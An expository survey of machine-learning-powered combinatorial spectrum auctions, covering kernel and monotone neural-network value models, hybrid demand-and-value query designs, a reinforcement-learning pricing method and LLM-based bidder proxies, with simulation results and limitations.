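In simulated spectrum auctions, learned valuations perform far better than one would expect from the worst-case bounds. After 100 questions per bidder, the most successful design finds allocations with an efficiency of 95% to 100%, where efficiency is the allocation's total value as a percentage of the best possible. These results don't contradict the bounds, because the simulated bidders' valuations come from fairly short formulas and the auctioneer only has to find a good allocation.

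The usual benchmark is the combinatorial clock auction, which raised about $20 billion for governments between 2012 and 2014. The auctioneer announces a price for each licence, bidders name the bundles they would buy, and the price of every over-demanded licence rises by a fixed percentage, often 5%. The process can be slow. Canada's 2014 auction took 108 rounds over 22 business days, according to *Fast Iterative Combinatorial Auctions via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Paul Tosta, Arnold and Brero, 2026).

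### Learning during the auction

Brero, Lubin and Seuken (2019), in *Machine Learning-powered Iterative Combinatorial Auctions*, replace the prices with value queries. The auction works as follows:

1. Ask each bidder to value some random bundles.
2. Fit a separate model to each bidder's answers, and use it to predict her value for every other bundle.
3. Find the allocation with the highest total predicted value.
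4. Ask each bidder to value the bundle she would get in that allocation, or a similar new one if she has already valued it. Then return to step 2.
5. When the questions run out, choose the best allocation using only the values that bidders reported.

For example, suppose a bidder values licence A at 1 and licences A and B together at 10. An additive model would predict 9 for B alone. If this is too high, B is likely to appear in the bidder's predicted bundle, so the auctioneer will ask about it and correct the mistake. Underestimates are more dangerous, because the auctioneer may never ask about a bundle that looks worthless.

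Taking each round's questions from a single allocation also makes the answers easier to use. If the auctioneer chose each bidder's question separately, it might ask everyone about the same popular licences, which only one bidder could have.

Brero and colleagues predict values with kernel regression, which estimates a bundle's value from its similarity to bundles the bidder has already valued. The kernel is the formula for similarity. A linear kernel gives an additive model, and a quadratic kernel also allows for interactions between pairs of items. Exponential and Gaussian kernels can represent any valuation. The table shows how these models performed in LSVM, a simulated auction of 18 licences, when trained only on random bundles.

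| Kernel | Average prediction error | Efficiency of the predicted best allocation |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 18.9 | 78.6% |
| Quadratic | 15.1 | 92.6% |
| Gaussian | 12.8 | 87.3% |
| Exponential | 11.5 | 84.7% |

The most accurate model didn't lead to the best allocation. With the quadratic kernel, the search found the allocation with the highest predicted value in under a second. With the Gaussian and exponential kernels, the search reached its one-minute limit and returned the allocation with the highest predicted value it had found by then.

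Brero and colleagues therefore used the quadratic kernel in the full auction. In MRVM, a simulation of a large Canadian auction with 98 licences and ten bidders, their auction reached 96.4% efficiency with 500 queries per bidder. The clock auction reached 94.2%, even though its bidders could submit 500 extra bids at the end. In LSVM, the clock auction did slightly better, with 99.9% against 99.6%.

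### Networks that never lower a value

A standard neural network may wrongly predict that adding a licence makes a bundle less valuable. Weissteiner, Heiss and colleagues (2021), in *Monotone-Value Neural Networks*, rule this out by requiring all the network's weights to be non-negative. Each neuron adds up its weighted inputs and a constant that is zero or negative, and its output is

min(1, max(0, total)).

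A single neuron can represent two substitutes or two complements. Suppose both items have a weight of 1. If the constant is 0, the output is 1 for either item alone and 1 for both, so the items are substitutes, like a blue shirt and a red one. If the constant is −1, the output is 0 for either item alone and 1 for both, so they are complements, like a left shoe and a right one.

Weissteiner and colleagues prove that such networks can represent any valuation exactly, but their construction needs two layers of 2^n − 1 neurons, so the limits on short descriptions still apply. In practice they use small networks, which fit the known answers and give reasonable estimates of the rest.

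The restriction helps most when data are scarce. After training on 100 bundles in MRVM, the monotone network explained 83% of the variation in a local bidder's values, compared with 49% for a standard network. In LSVM auctions with 100 value queries per bidder, it reduced the efficiency loss from 2.9% to 0.7%.

### Combining prices and values

Bidders in real spectrum auctions usually answer demand queries, not value queries. In *Machine Learning-Powered Combinatorial Clock Auction*, Soumalias, Weissteiner and colleagues (2023) train monotone networks on such answers. The network predicts which bundle the bidder would buy. If it assigns a surplus of 30 to that bundle and 22 to the one she chose, the training error is 8, and training adjusts the weights to reduce it. In this auction, known as ML-CCA, the auctioneer uses the networks to choose the prices most likely to clear the market.

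Demand queries alone can miss the best allocation. Suppose there are ten identical licences. Ana values any one of them at 100 and has no use for more. Ben values all ten at 94, nine at 84, and fewer at nothing. He buys all ten at any price up to 9.40 per licence and none at higher prices. He would prefer nine to ten only at a price above 10, when nine would cost more than they are worth to him. The auctioneer therefore never sees him choose nine. Using only the bundles Ana and Ben have chosen, it can do no better than give Ana one licence, for a total value of 100. If it asked Ben what nine licences were worth to him, it could give him nine and Ana the tenth, for a total of 184.

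Soumalias, Heiss and colleagues (2024), in *Prices, Bids, Values*, therefore start with 40 demand queries and follow them with 60 value queries. The switch can mislead the auctioneer, because a purchase shows only that a bundle is worth at least its price. Suppose a bidder chose a bundle priced at 10 that is worth 100 to her. If a value query then revealed that another bundle was worth 20 to her, the auctioneer would wrongly prefer the second bundle. To prevent this, each bidder's first value query is about the bundle she would currently receive. Without this query, efficiency in MRVM fell by 7.3 percentage points at the switch and took 20 more queries to recover.

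The table compares the hybrid auction with earlier designs in four simulated domains. BOCA, which Weissteiner and others introduced in 2023, uses only value queries and deliberately explores bundles whose values are uncertain. Each auction had 100 queries per bidder, and the figures show the percentage of the best possible total value that each auction lost.

| Domain | Licences | Bidders | Hybrid | BOCA | ML-CCA | Clock auction | Random search |
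|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSVM | 18 | 7 | 0.00 | – | 1.77 | 9.60 | 30.34 |
| LSVM | 18 | 6 | 0.04 | 0.39 | 8.36 | 17.44 | 31.73 |
| SRVM | 29 | 7 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.41 | 0.37 | 28.56 |
| MRVM | 98 | 10 | 4.81 | 7.77 | 6.94 | 7.53 | 48.79 |

The Canadian auction that MRVM imitates raised $5.27 billion, so each percentage point there is worth at least $50 million. But the hybrid auction raised less revenue than BOCA in MRVM, at 28% of the best total value compared with 42%. Each simulated MRVM auction also took about a week of computing, although this would matter less in a real auction with only one or two rounds a day.

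### Asking for information instead of an immediate sale

All these designs choose the question that looks best now, but a less promising question may make the next one much better. Paul Tosta and colleagues illustrate this with one item and two bidders, whose values are 2 and 1 with probability 25%, 4 and 3 with probability 35%, or 6 and 5 with probability 40%. A price clears the market if it lies between the two values.

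A Bayesian method that looks only one step ahead starts at a price of 5, which has the best chance of clearing the market immediately. If this fails, neither bidder wants the item and both other cases remain possible, so the method takes 1.85 rounds on average. Paul Tosta and colleagues trained a neural network, FastCombo, to minimise the total number of rounds, and it learned to start at about 3.5. If neither bidder wants to buy at that price, their values must be 2 and 1, and if both do, 6 and 5. The second price therefore always clears the market, and the average falls to 1.65 rounds. In a similar example with 1,000 possible pairs of values, always choosing the price most likely to clear the market takes 334 rounds on average, when ten would be enough.

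The advantage was less clear in larger simulations, where each bidder wanted one particular bundle. FastCombo cleared the market at a competitive rate and chose prices 300 to 900 times faster than the Bayesian method, not counting training time. But among the auctions that every method cleared, the Bayesian method needed fewer rounds on average in three of the four domains.

### Why the results are so much better than the bounds

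For 98 items, the worst-case guarantee for XOS valuations is a factor of about ten. Even this guarantee doesn't cover most of these simulations, because their bidders often value neighbouring licences more highly together than separately, which violates subadditivity. Without some other structure in the valuations, the auctioneer could learn almost nothing about the remaining bundles from 100 answers.

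The simulated valuations are highly structured. In GSVM, each extra licence of interest raises a bundle's value by a certain percentage, so the value is a sum of terms for single licences and pairs. A quadratic model with 171 weights can represent it exactly, although there are 262,143 non-empty bundles. SRVM has only three kinds of licence, with 6, 14 and 9 copies, so there are only 1,050 distinct bundles. The hard matroids of Balcan and Harvey have no such short description, and no choice of value queries would make them predictable. Some structure is therefore necessary for accurate prediction. All four simulators have it, so these experiments can't show how quickly performance would decline without it.

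The choice of questions explains much of the difference between auctions in the same domain. With the quadratic kernel, the predicted best allocation in LSVM was 92.6% efficient after training on random bundles, while the full auction reached 99.6%. With the additive model, the figures were 78.6% and 98.3%. This comparison is approximate, because the paper gives the size of the largest random sample as 200 in one place and 500 in another, while the full auction used 500 queries. Random search does even worse, partly because randomly chosen bundles often overlap and can't be sold together.

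Soumalias and colleagues also tested the hybrid auction in reverse, with 80 value queries followed by 20 demand queries. In LSVM the efficiency loss rose from 0.04% to 5.12%. The order doesn't fully explain this increase, since BOCA lost only 0.39% without any demand queries. The reversed auction also used model settings tuned for the original order.

The auctioneer's goal is also much easier than predicting every value. Brero and colleagues prove that if N bidders take part, the efficiency loss is at most

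N·(δ₁ + δ₂)/V*,

where V* is the best total value, δ₁ is the largest prediction error for any bidder's bundle in the predicted best allocation, and δ₂ is the same for the truly best allocation. With ten bidders, a best total of 1,000 and errors of at most 2, the loss is at most 4%. The reason is that the truly best allocation can't have a higher predicted total than the chosen one, so only errors in these two allocations can make the auctioneer choose wrongly. All other predictions could be badly wrong. The auctioneer can't check this condition in advance, however, because it doesn't know the best allocation.

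Soumalias and colleagues measured the models' accuracy on random bundles and on bundles that the bidder would choose at random prices. The table shows the average error for a national bidder in MRVM, as a percentage of the average bundle's value.

| Training data | Random bundles | Bundles the bidder would choose |
|---|---|---|
| 60 random value queries | 5.2% | 23.6% |
| 60 demand queries | 10.3% | 12.8% |
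| 40 demand and 20 random value queries | 3.7% | 4.4% |

A model trained on random bundles predicts the values of similar bundles well, but it predicts poorly on the bundles that matter for the allocation. The PMAC (probably mostly approximately correct) guarantee has the same weakness, because it covers only most of the bundles drawn from the training distribution, and these may not include the ones that matter.

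In the other domains, the mixture of queries didn't always produce the most accurate valuations. In LSVM, the valuations learned from it had an average error of 46% on random bundles and 33% on bundles the bidder would choose, yet the hybrid auction lost only 0.04% of the best total value. The auction's own value queries were better targeted than the random ones in the accuracy test, but the result suggests that an auctioneer can get very close to the best total value even when the learned valuations are inaccurate overall.

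### Language models as bidders

In the auctions described so far, bidders answer only with numbers or bundles. *Accelerated Preference Elicitation with LLM-Based Proxies* (Huang, Lock and colleagues, 2025) tests whether an auction would need fewer questions if bidders could describe their tastes in words. Each bidder has a proxy, a program that asks her questions and bids on her behalf. The proxy can use a language model to guess the value of bundles she hasn't mentioned.

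Language models also play the bidders. A model first writes a description of a person, including why they are shopping, what some bundles are worth to them, and which items they see as substitutes or complements. It then uses this description to assign a value to each of the 64 bundles that can be made from six items. Huang and colleagues created 27 such bidders, who bid in groups of three for electronics, jams and chutneys, or scooters and bikes.

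The baseline proxy, based on the work of Lahaie and Parkes, uses value and demand queries to learn a list of bundles and their values. It took ten interactions with each bidder to reach 75% efficiency. A proxy that also guessed the missing values needed four, and one that began with an open question about the bidder's preferences needed two. The proxies lowered the values they guessed by 25%, because overestimates can push up prices and make a bidder pay more than a bundle is worth to her.

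Guesses are less useful for reaching the exact optimum. Huang and colleagues therefore built a hybrid proxy that switches to the classical method after ten rounds and gradually reduces the influence of the guesses. The hybrid kept the fast start and eventually found the best allocation, but it needed about ten more interactions than the classical proxy to learn a valuation exactly.

The experiment's main weakness is that the same model, GPT-4o mini, played both the bidders and their proxies. The proxy may have guessed well because it shared the bidder's assumptions about what a jar of jam is worth. Gemini 1.5 Flash produced broadly similar values from the same descriptions, so the values don't depend on a single model. But this doesn't show that a proxy could guess a real person's values after one question. Huang and colleagues suggest testing the proxies on people.

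### How real bidders might differ

The simulated bidders in the spectrum auctions know the value of every bundle and answer every question correctly, which real bidders may not do. Brero and colleagues cite laboratory experiments in which people answering demand queries considered only a few bundles they had picked in advance, which reduced efficiency by 4% to 11%. This loss is larger than most of the differences between the learning-based auctions.

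Researchers disagree about which questions are easier for people to answer. Soumalias and colleagues argue that the laboratory setting was misleading because participants had a formula for their values, which made value queries unusually easy. A telecoms company has no such formula and may find it easier to compare licences at given prices than to value a random collection of them. But Soumalias and colleagues acknowledge that there is little research on this, and their own experiments don't measure how hard the questions are.

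Bidders may also have reason to lie. In an example by Brero and colleagues, a bidder values licence A at 2, licence B at 1.1 and both together at 2. If she answers truthfully about B, she wins it for 1 and gains 0.1. If she says B is worth only 0.9, the auctioneer asks her about A instead, and she wins A for the same price and gains 1. Letting bidders volunteer a value for a bundle of their choice removes the need for this lie.

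Brero and colleagues also simulated a bidder who tried to lower her payment by exaggerating her values for bundles she wasn't going to win. Even with information about the other bidders that she wouldn't normally have, she made no statistically significant gain. But they tested only this one kind of strategy, with a single dishonest bidder at a time.
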